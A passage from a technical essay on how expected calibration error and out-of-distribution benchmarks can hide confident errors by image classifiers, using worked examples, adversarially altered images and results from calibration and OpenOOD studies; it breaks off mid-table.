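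Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a test set rarely contains two images with exactly the same one, and nobody can measure the accuracy at a confidence of exactly 0.8731. In practice, researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, called bins, and compare averages within each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

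The table applies this to ten predictions and five bins. The two lowest bins are empty.

| Bin | Confidence of right predictions | Confidence of wrong predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

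The bins hold two, three and five of the ten predictions, so ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.175.

With ten bins instead of five, the same predictions give an ECE of 0.365. For example, the right prediction at 0.55 and the wrong one at 0.45 shared a bin before, so their gaps cancelled, but the narrower bins separate them and both gaps count. An ECE figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of bins is also reported.

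Narrow bins contain fewer predictions, so chance affects their measured accuracy more. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains ten predictions, all with a confidence of 0.80. On average eight will be right, but in a given test it may be seven or nine, and the expected absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.097. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, the expected gap shrinks to about 0.010. Chance therefore biases the binned estimate upwards while cancellation within bins biases it downwards, and the net bias depends on the bins and the size of the test set.

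No choice of bins fully solves this. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that no method can estimate the exact ECE with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. Their alternative, rankECE, compares predictions with similar confidences, and they find that it tracks the exact ECE better than binned estimates do.

### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

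The current interest in ECE owes much to Guo and colleagues, who found in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, although studies from 2005 had found neural networks to be well calibrated. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins to compute ECE. The table shows some of their results for temperature scaling.

| Test images | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 0.83% |
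| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| SVHN house numbers | ResNet-152 | 0.44% | 0.17% |

On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 was more accurate than the much older LeNet, but its ECE was more than three times as high. Guo and colleagues found that ECE grew with network depth and width and fell with stronger weight decay, though they did not claim to have shown the cause. They proposed that a large network eventually classifies nearly all its training images correctly, after which it can reduce the training loss only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same test images rose.

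More flexible corrections did not do better. Matrix scaling, which fits a table of numbers instead of a single one, overfitted the held-out images and so raised ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. The success of a single number suggests that these networks were too confident by a similar factor on most ordinary images.

Calibration in recent models varies with how they were trained. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers were consistently better calibrated when they were fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad collections of images) than when they were trained from scratch. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training language models to follow instructions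 tends to make their calibration worse.

### How certain errors disappear in the average

Suppose that a share p of a test set consists of nonsense images, that the network labels each of them with certainty, and that all these labels count as wrong. No prediction can contribute a gap larger than 1, so if the ordinary images alone have an ECE of E, the whole set has

ECE ≤ (1 − p) × E + p

If 1% of the images are nonsense, ECE rises by at most 0.01. A network with an ECE of 0.01 on ordinary images would have an ECE of at most 0.0199 on the mixed set, which is close to ResNet-152's value on ImageNet after temperature scaling. Someone who saw only this figure would have no reason to suspect that the network assigns very high confidence to static.

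Nonsense images can even lower ECE. If a network's top bin holds 5,000 ordinary photographs with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 98%, the network is slightly underconfident and its ECE is 0.02. Adding 100 nonsense images that it labels wrongly with 100% confidence reduces ECE to zero, because the network is then right on 4,900 of the 5,100 images and its confidences also add up to 4,900.

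Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove in *Beyond ECE* that, for any set of N predictions with at least one error, confidences can be assigned that keep ECE below 1/N while the confidence in that error is as close to 1 as one likes. With 10,000 test images, ECE could be below 0.0001 even though the network is almost certain of a wrong answer. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

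### Different images with the same confidence

Cancellation can hide a larger share of errors than dilution, which hides them only when they are rare. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 photographs a confidence of 0.90 and labels 900 correctly. Accuracy equals confidence, so ECE is zero however many bins there are.

Suppose also that the 900 photographs were taken in clear weather and the 100 in thick fog. The confidence is then 0.10 too low for every clear photograph and 0.90 too high for every foggy one. The errors in each group total 90, but they are in opposite directions, so they cancel.

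Perez-Lebel and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 under the name grouping loss. Grouping loss measures how far each image's own chance of a correct label lies from the average chance among images with the same confidence. In the fog example, the average squared distance is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. It would be zero only if every image at a confidence of 0.90 had a 90% chance of a correct label.

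*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of calibration theory, gives a medical example. A model predicts the risk of a disease and is calibrated over all patients, but its predictions are wrong for patients with a certain medical history. There are so few of these patients that the overall calibration error hardly changes, but no doctor should use the model for them.

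The fog example also shows that calibrated confidence can be uninformative. The classifier assigns all 1,000 photographs a confidence of 0.90, which is its average accuracy, and Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor that always outputs the average is perfectly calibrated. Because every photograph gets the same confidence, the score can't be used to find the 100 that need a second look.

Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 language models on seven sets of questions, mostly scientific, and collected 685,000 responses. In a multiple-choice experiment, many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer for almost every question. When confidence is nearly constant, ECE is roughly the gap between that confidence and overall accuracy. A model that is always about 99% confident would have an ECE of about 0.02 on an easy test where it gets 97% right, and about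 0.54 on a hard one where it gets 45% right. The ECE would be lower on the first test because the questions are easier, since the model's confidence is equally uninformative on both. Müller and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against confidence next to each ECE figure and show how many answers fall in each bin.

A tiny change in confidence can expose errors that averaging hid. If the classifier gives the foggy photographs a confidence of 0.8999 instead of 0.90, they are no longer averaged with the clear ones, and the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.8999 ≈ 0.18. The change would make no difference to anyone using the classifier. Gopalan and Hu regard this as a serious defect, because a good measure should not change much when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%. Binning mostly prevents such jumps, but they still occur when a small change moves predictions across the edge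 of a bin.

### When the images change but their labels stay valid

In a foggy month, half of the photographs might show fog. The classifier still labels the clear ones correctly and the foggy ones wrongly, with a confidence of 0.90 for both. Its accuracy is now 50% and its ECE is 0.40, because its underconfidence on clear photographs no longer cancels out its overconfidence on foggy ones.

This is an example of covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that such a shift preserves calibration exactly when, among inputs with the same confidence, the average true probability of each class is the same before and after the shift. The inputs can otherwise change by any amount.

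Their example has a single input x and two classes. The model gives class 1 a probability of 1 − 0.25x², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. The inputs first cluster around −0.5 and later around +0.5. Both probabilities are the same at x and −x. For example, at both x = −1 and x = 1, the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, while the true probability is 0.5. Moving the inputs from one side to the other therefore leaves the model as badly calibrated as before.

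In the fog example, the average chance of a correct label at a confidence of 0.90 falls from 90% to 50%, so the condition fails. Dong and colleagues turn their condition into a training loss that uses unlabelled images from the new setting. The loss needs an estimate of the true class probabilities, which comes from an extra output layer on the same network. If that layer is as wrong about fog as the classifier is, the method could miss the problem.

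Roschewitz and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Ovadia and colleagues on the practical importance of such shifts, but note that for years most researchers still tested calibration methods on images from the same source as the training data. Studies of shifts mostly used artificial ones, such as standard photographs with added blur or noise. Roschewitz and colleagues instead trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including mammograms from another scanner, tissue samples with a different stain and wildlife photographs from other places. All the images still had valid labels.

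Fine-tuning from a foundation model improved calibration on the shifted images whichever correction was applied afterwards. Averaging the predictions of several networks also helped. For single networks, the most effective correction was to add unrelated images, about a tenth as many as the ordinary ones, to the held-out set used for calibration. These were photographs of textures, and they helped even when the task was reading medical scans. With these images added, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifts.

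The same correction often made calibration worse on images from the original source. A likely reason is that the texture images lower confidence on all inputs. This helps on shifted images, where networks tend to be too confident, but not on images from the original source. For averaged networks, the texture images often made calibration worse on both kinds.

Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every image, so it cannot lower confidence on foggy images while raising it on clear ones. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, observe that softmax outputs are often too confident on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and not confident enough on familiar ones, even when calibrated on average over the held-out set.

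Their method, also called JUCAL, fits two numbers to a group of networks. One divides the logits, as temperature scaling does, and the other increases or reduces the disagreement between the networks. The second number has little effect where the networks agree, but increasing their disagreement where they differ lowers the average confidence. In tests on text classification, JUCAL reduced the loss by up to 15% compared with existing methods. It can only help with unfamiliar inputs on which the networks disagree, so it would not lower the confidence on an image that all of them give the same label with certainty.

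### What a low ECE does guarantee

ECE is still a reasonable measure of calibration across a population of labelled inputs, and calibration is useful to someone who makes many decisions about that population. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with a rain forecast. They assign a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 to getting wet without one. If the chance of rain is q, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − q) with the umbrella and 0.9 × q without it. These are equal at q = 0.1, so the best rule is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%.

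Someone whose only information is a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, using the forecast in place of the true chance. Their expected cost is the same as if the forecast were the true chance of rain each day. This holds even if the forecaster overlooks something that would distinguish the wet days from the dry ones.

By the same reasoning, someone who acts on all 1,000 predictions in the fog example can correctly plan for about 100 mistakes. But an expected calibration error of zero is not evidence that each photograph has a 90% chance of a correct label.

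Average calibration is easy to confuse with reliability on a single input because people who want calibrated confidence often want it for single cases. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a car that should rely on other sensors, and a diagnosis that should go to a doctor, when the network's confidence is low. Both depend on confidence being low for the particular input that causes trouble. A low ECE supports that only on average, and only for inputs from the tested population.

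### Other measures and the failures they remove

Guo and colleagues also report maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.33 in the example with ten predictions. With this measure, well-calibrated bins can't hide a bad one, but errors within a bin can still cancel. In the example with 5,000 photographs and 100 nonsense images, the largest gap would also be zero.

Proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises on average by stating the true probability, avoid that cancellation. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, and the log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the true outcome). Neither needs bins, and neither jumps when a confidence changes slightly, although the log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero.

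Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose the calibrated size ratio (CSR), which counts only wrong predictions and gives more weight to the confident ones:

CSR = (1 / number of predictions) × sum over wrong predictions of 1 / (1 − confidence)

They argue that the same gap matters more at high confidence. At a confidence of 0.55, a gap of 0.05 means that 50% of the predictions are wrong instead of 45%. At 0.95, it means that 10% are wrong instead of 5%, which doubles the errors, but ECE gives both gaps the same weight. Perfect calibration gives a CSR of 1. A CSR of 10 means that a calibrated classifier would need ten times as many predictions to produce such errors by chance.

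They combine CSR with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of total confidence placed on correct predictions. This equals ordinary accuracy if confidence is unrelated to whether predictions are correct.

The next table applies these measures to two of the failures. The middle column covers 1,000 predictions that all have a confidence of 0.90, of which 900 are right. The last column shows how each measure changes when wrong predictions with a confidence of 0.9999 make up 1% of a test set. For simplicity, the Brier score and log loss here use only whether the predicted label is right as the outcome.

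| Measure | Every confidence 0.90, 90% right | Effect of 1% near-certain errors |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | adds at most 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | contributes 0.01 |
| Log loss | 0.325 | contributes 0.092 |
| CSR | 1 | contributes 100 |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy | 0.90 | lowers it by about 0.01 |

The Brier score and log loss penalise a classifier that gives every prediction the same confidence, even if that confidence matches its accuracy. A classifier that separated right predictions from wrong ones could bring both scores close to zero, while ECE is zero in either case. But a Brier score of 0.09 does not identify the cause of the error. Gopalan and Hu explain that a high squared error may come from a poor model or from outcomes that nobody could predict. Like ECE, the Brier score is also an average, so rare errors have little effect on it.

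CSR removes the dilution, but it equals 1 when confidence is constant, so it must be used with the second measure. It is also undefined if a wrong prediction has a confidence of exactly 1, because the formula then divides by zero. Martin-Maroto and colleagues suggest capping confidence just below 1, but have not fully studied how stable the result is.

A correction meant to improve calibration can make confident errors worse. CSR was tested on 15 datasets with XGBoost, which uses decision trees rather than neural networks. Without correction, CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets. After isotonic regression, a common correction that replaces confidence with a rising series of steps, it was that high on ten. If the top step contains only correct predictions in the held-out data, isotonic regression gives later predictions on that step a confidence of exactly 1,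 and any error among them then raises CSR enormously. Platt scaling, the method from which temperature scaling derives, fits a smooth curve instead, and no dataset exceeded the threshold after it.

Gopalan and Hu's survey covers two ideas that address other failures. Smooth calibration error does not jump when predictions change slightly, but it does not extend well beyond two possible outcomes. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many chosen groups as well as overall, so it would expose the foggy photographs if fog were one of the groups. To expose unrecognisable images in the same way, someone would first have to identify them, which is what the detector was supposed to do.

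None of these measures can establish how reliable a model is on inputs unlike those in the test set. Martin-Maroto and colleagues warn that a safe CSR may become misleading once the inputs change after deployment. All of the measures also require someone to decide whether each image's predicted label is right.

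## Which answer counts as correct when nobody can recognise the image

The correct label for an ordinary photograph of a dog is "dog", but it is less obvious which label is correct for coloured static made from that photograph. The near-zero ECE on Borji's altered images depends on which label is counted as correct.

### Where the label of an altered image comes from

Borji scores each altered image against the original photograph's label and keeps only images that still get this label. Whatever the altered images look like, accuracy is therefore 1 by definition, and the gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0 because the search has already pushed confidence to almost 1.

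His original definition of these images would give the opposite result. In 2022, Borji wrote it in terms of an oracle g, meaning a human expert or the best possible classifier:

g(x′) ≠ g(x)  and  f(x′) = g(x)

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the altered image and f gives the network's label. The two conditions imply that f(x′) ≠ g(x′), so the network always disagrees with the oracle g about the altered image. Measured against the oracle, the network's accuracy is 0 and its ECE is about 1. In practice, Borji replaces the oracle with the photograph's label and a minimum distance, so every answer counted as wrong under the oracle now counts as correct.

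Researchers who add blur or noise to test photographs normally keep the original label. This makes sense as long as the labelled object, such as a dog, is still visible, but it becomes doubtful once the alteration removes that object.

At the largest alteration, one of the pilot's 12 answers matched the photograph's label, one was a different label and ten were "cannot tell". The network gave the photograph's label every time, so its score depends heavily on which answer counts as correct. The table shows its predictions scored in six ways. Since the network's confidence is always about 1, ECE is about 1 minus the share of predictions that match the answer counted as correct.

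| What counts as the correct answer | Share of matches | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph's label | 1 | 0 |
| People's answers, leaving out "cannot tell" | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| People's answers, counting "cannot tell" as a tenth of a vote for each label | 2 of 12 | 0.83 |
| People's answers, counting "cannot tell" as a mismatch | 1 of 12 | 0.92 |
| "None of these" for every image | 0 | 1 |
| No correct answer exists | undefined | undefined |

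The images, labels and confidences are the same in every row, so the differences in ECE come entirely from the labelling convention. The last row follows because the usual calibration measures all require correct labels, an assumption that *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, points out.

The values based on people's answers are rough. In the fourth row, Borji's interval of 0% to 25% for human accuracy gives an ECE between 0.75 and 1.

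### The search decides whether the label matches

The photograph's label matches the network's only because that label was the search's target. Suppose a second search starts from the same dog photograph and changes it just as much, but with "truck" as the target. If it succeeds, the result is again static, but the network now assigns almost 100% confidence to "truck" while the photograph's label is "dog". A test set with 100 images of each kind would have 50% accuracy and an ECE of about 0.5. With only the second kind, the ECE would be about 1.

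Such a search would probably succeed, since Salvatore and colleagues could start from random noise and reach a class they chose. A person could not tell the two kinds of static apart, and the network would be equally confident in both. An ECE of zero on the first kind of static therefore doesn't show how far to trust a confident label on static in general.

### Evidence that networks use real patterns people miss

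The network's label may be correct even when people cannot recognise the image. The image may still contain usable information, and a network trained on thousands of photographs may have learned to use it.

The most direct evidence comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They removed pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs, each time choosing those whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its label, until only 5% remained. These pixels, about 51 of 1,024, kept their original colours on a blank background. On average, the networks were slightly more confident about these reduced images than about the full photographs.

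Four people tried to classify the remnants of 100 photographs that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour explains the difference, since blue pixels make an airplane, a ship or a bird more likely.

They then trained new networks on nothing but the remnants of the training photographs and tested them on the remnants of the test photographs.

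| Network design | Original network, full photographs | Original network, selected 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain statistical patterns that hold across the dataset. On ImageNet, a network trained on only 10% of the pixels classified 71.4% of test images correctly, compared with about 77% for the same design on full photographs. The pixels that were enough for a confident label often lay outside the object. For "pizza", they showed the edge of the plate and the table, and for "traffic light", they showed the sky.

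The results for selected pixels probably overstate how much information a remnant contains. A network that had seen the whole test photograph chose those pixels to support its own label, so the choice itself can reveal that label to the new network. Random pixels avoid this problem, and networks trained on them still reached 50% to 54% accuracy. Even a random twentieth of a small photograph therefore contains enough information to classify it much more accurately than by guessing.

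Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make a related case for patterns too faint to see. For two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

The feature is robust if the average stays positive even after someone makes the most damaging small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

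To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues changed each CIFAR-10 training image very slightly so that a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks like clear photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

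When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network was right on 63.3% of the ordinary photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a second version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled "horse". A network that had learned only the visible shapes would then call real dogs horses and score close to zero, but this one was right 43.7% of the time. It must have learned from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

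Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon". A change counts as small, or a pattern as meaningless, only by human standards. On this view, an altered photograph that people see as static could still contain plenty of real evidence for "dog", and the network would be right to label it that way.

### Why the label may still be an error

Altered ImageNet photographs transfer poorly to other networks, which counts against this view. Borji concludes that the remaining signal is "idiosyncratic to the source model".

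He also tried to predict which altered CIFAR-10 photographs would keep their label on a second network, VGG-11. For alterations of size 2.5, the closeness of an image's features to those of the training data was a useful predictor (AUROC 0.73). At size 8 it was no better than chance, and at size 16 the relationship reversed (0.39). How well the outlines survived did not predict transfer at any size. But VGG-11 still gave the original label to almost half of the images at size 16, and to far fewer of the noise controls, so the two networks must share some of the signal on small photographs.

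A pattern can occur throughout the data without every network using it, so low transfer between networks doesn't prove that the pattern is missing. One ResNet18 classified remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but another, which differed only in its random starting values, was only 25.8% accurate on them. When Carter and colleagues trained networks of a different design on such remnants, however, the new networks learned to classify them well.

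Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separate two kinds of ordinary adversarial example. One kind uses patterns from the data, and the other, which they call adversarial bugs, exploits a flaw specific to one network. To tell them apart, they train four more copies of the network from different starting values and measure how much the alteration changes the copies' predictions. They count the alteration as using patterns from the data if it changes those predictions about as much as replacing the image with a real one of the new class would.

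The two kinds also respond differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Examples from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those designed not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. Crawford and colleagues found that very small alterations often exploit blind spots, while larger ones mostly use patterns from the data.

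Crawford and colleagues studied much smaller changes than Borji's, and their photographs stayed recognisable, so that last result does not establish that Borji's large alterations also use real patterns. Borji included random resizing among his defences, but he made new images to get past each defence, so his result does not show whether existing images would keep their label when resized. Training a new network on his altered images and testing it on ordinary photographs would be more informative. Ilyas and colleagues ran this kind of experiment, but Borji did not. Even if the new network scored well, the experiment would need a control in which the search aimed for wrong labels, because the search could have added the evidence for "dog" instead of preserving it from the photograph.

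A real pattern would still not be enough to make the label trustworthy. Carter and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that did well on test images but relied on rulers, which dermatologists tend to place next to a mole when they already suspect cancer. Rulers predict cancer in that dataset, but they would predict nothing in a clinic that photographs every mole with one. A doctor there who did not know that the classifier relied on rulers would have no reason to doubt its result.

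Static is a harder case because it contains nothing the doctor or driver can check. The network can be right about which photograph the static came from, and Borji's accuracy of 100% measures this. But someone relying on the classifier wants to know what is in front of the camera and whether the image is good enough to tell. For that purpose, near-certainty about static is an error even when the label matches the photograph.

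### Using people's answers as the target

If the photograph's label is a poor standard, we can ask people instead. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs from 2,571 participants, about 51 for each photograph. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the share of people who chose each label, so a blurry animal might be 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% deer.

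Peterson and colleagues also trained networks to reproduce these shares. Doing so instead of training on single labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the collection of photographs least similar to it. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. The training images were ordinary photographs, so these results don't show how the networks would respond to static.

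ECE can also mislead when people recognise an image but disagree about its label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) considers a model that predicts human opinion perfectly. If 75 of 100 people choose label A for an item, the model gives A a probability of 75%. Researchers usually treat the majority label as correct, and the model's top label always matches it. On such items, the model's accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 75%, so its ECE is 0.25 even though its probabilities match people's opinions exactly.

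Baan and colleagues confirmed this on pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether one follows from the other. The perfect model had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, a language model, had 0.14. After temperature scaling, RoBERTa's ECE was only 0.03. They propose measuring the distance between the model's probabilities and people's answers for each item instead:

DistCE = ½ × sum over labels of |model's probability − share of people who chose the label|

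A perfect model scores 0 on this measure. Temperature scaling barely improved RoBERTa's average, from 0.26 to 0.22, and it reduced the number of items on which the model matched people almost exactly.

DistCE needs no bins and can be computed for a single image if enough people have labelled it. When a network gives one label a probability of 1, DistCE is 1 minus the share of people who chose that label. On the pilot's most heavily altered images, the average DistCE would be about 0.92 if "cannot tell" counts as an eleventh answer.

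*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) computes ECE against one person's answer, drawn at random for each item, and averages the result over 100 draws. Baan and colleagues' perfect model would do well on this test, because an answer it gave with 75% confidence would match a random person's answer 75% of the time.

In a small artificial example, people split 70 to 30 on one group of items, and the majority label was always the same. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowered the usual ECE from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against individual answers from 6.26% to 9.64%. The scaling increased confidence because the majority label was never wrong. Fitting to the photograph's label on altered images would have the same effect in a more extreme form. Every prediction counts as right, so the best temperature would be as close to zero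 as possible, which pushes confidence even closer to 1.

Scoring a network against people's answers also penalises it for correctly detecting something they overlook, such as an early tumour. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full spread of answers when experts persistently disagree because the concept itself is ambiguous. Whether a tumour is present does not depend on opinion, and a later biopsy can confirm it. When a photograph has been turned into static, the only later check is to look up the file it came from.

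### Giving "cannot tell" a place in the score

CIFAR-10H has the same weakness as Zhou and Firestone's experiments, because participants had to pick a listed label even if they recognised nothing. If their guesses spread evenly across the ten labels, each gets 10%, the same result as for an image that really could be any of the ten things. If people guess by colour, a patch of blue static might come out as 50% airplane and 50% ship, although nobody saw either.

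*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) comes closer to what is needed. Its 480 participants saw images of handwritten and artificial digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. "Yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as either 1 or 0.5, and each person's answers are then scaled to add up to 1. If "unsure" counts as 0.5, someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes 67% to 4 and 33% to 9. Someone who answers "no" to all ten digits puts the image in an extra class for non-digits.

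This separates uncertainty between listed labels ("it could be a 4 or a 9") from the judgement that none of them applies ("this is not a digit"). A single "cannot tell" button combines the two. Computer-generated labels can also differ from what people see. For the artificial digits, a program blended pairs of digits and another network supplied the labels. People's most common answer differed from the supplied label on about 33% of these images, compared with about 3% for ordinary handwritten digits.

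Pavlovic and colleagues avoid ECE because it looks only at the top label. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead:

divergence = sum over answers of (share of people) × ln(share of people / model's probability)

If anyone chooses "not a digit" and the model gives that answer a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite. A classifier with only the ten usual outputs can't be scored this way on such images unless someone adds an eleventh output or caps the penalty. DistCE avoids the problem because it never exceeds 1.

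Neither Pavlovic and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues tested images like Borji's. Pavlovic and colleagues' digits were ambiguous but mostly legible, and fewer than 1% of the handwritten ones ended up in the non-digit class. Scoring Borji's images this way would mainly require more people. Collecting 50 answers for each of his 200 photographs, as in CIFAR-10H, would take 10,000 judgements per alteration size, while the pilot collected between 12 and 23 per size.

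## What standard out-of-distribution benchmarks test and leave out

Researchers usually compare detectors on existing collections of labelled photographs. They treat one collection as familiar and the others as unfamiliar, and use the labels to decide which images a detector should flag. They rarely collect human judgements. Most of the evidence that softmax confidence and energy scores work as detectors comes from these tests, so it depends on which images the tests contain.

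### How OpenOOD v1.5 builds a test

Research groups used to choose their own test images. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) objected that some papers reported results only on collections that suited their method, and that scores on some benchmarks had passed 99%. They built a benchmark so that everyone could use the same data. Its 2023 successor, OpenOOD v1.5, covers 40 methods.

For the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training photographs. They used 9,000 of the 10,000 test photographs as ordinary inputs and kept the other 1,000 for choosing settings. They took the out-of-distribution (OOD) images from other collections, which they sorted into "near" and "far".

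| Classifier trained on | Near OOD images | Far OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures, Places365 scenes |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR-10, the near images show single objects, as CIFAR-10 itself does, and the far ones show digits, patterns or scenes. ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide images this way, so Zhang and colleagues labelled a collection "near" if existing detectors did badly on it and "far" if they did better.

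Benchmark designers have removed images whose classes overlap with the classifier's labels, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet. Some earlier papers tuned their detectors on the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate out-of-distribution (OOD) images for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the test.

The next table shows average AUROC for five detectors that need no retraining. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the closest training images. ASH sets most features to zero and simplifies the rest before computing a score.

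| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |

Energy clearly beats softmax confidence only on the far ImageNet images. ASH is the best of the five detectors on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure, which does retrain the network, reached 0.948 on near images and 0.960 on far ones.

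These figures date from 2023, and later gains have been moderate, such as CORE's improvement over energy scores in 2026. The kind of test image has changed little. In 2025, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* used three collections of photographs: NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD.

Borji's main experiment used the same network design as the CIFAR-10 test, but the ranking of two detectors was reversed. The nearest-neighbour detector, the best of the five on CIFAR-10, flagged none of his altered photographs, while the Mahalanobis detector, which does worse than softmax confidence in the table, flagged all of them.

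### Photographs of things people recognise

The OOD images in these tests show things that people can name or at least describe, such as a bottle, a house number, a plant or a woven surface. No individual image was selected for the classifier's high confidence in it. The results therefore estimate how often a detector misses a photograph of something new, but they are little evidence of how it handles images optimised to raise the classifier's confidence.

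OpenOOD v1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" version, which adds altered images of the known classes. They include 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, a collection with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The altered images all count as in-distribution because their labels have not changed, so a detector loses points for flagging them as out-of-distribution.

If someone added Borji's images to this test under their original labels, it would score softmax confidence and energy as fully correct for accepting all of them, and count the Mahalanobis detector's flags as errors.

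### How an average hides the worst inputs

Suppose that a detector ranks 95% of OOD inputs below every ordinary input and the remaining 5% above every ordinary input. AUROC compares random pairs of one ordinary and one OOD input, so it is

AUROC = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

This would be an excellent result in the OpenOOD table, even though the detector scores one OOD input in twenty as more familiar than any real photograph.

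Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, write both usual measures in a form that makes this easier to see. Let the rank of an OOD input be the share of ordinary inputs that look less familiar than it does. Then

AUROC = 1 − average rank of the OOD inputs

FPR95 = 1 − share of OOD inputs with a rank of at most 0.05

AUROC depends only on the average rank, so a few inputs with a rank of 1 barely affect it if the others are close to 0. FPR95 depends on how many inputs pass the threshold, not on how far above it they are.

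The table compares this detector with one whose scores follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, placed so that AUROC is also 0.95.

| Measure | Overlapping bell curves | Perfect except for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
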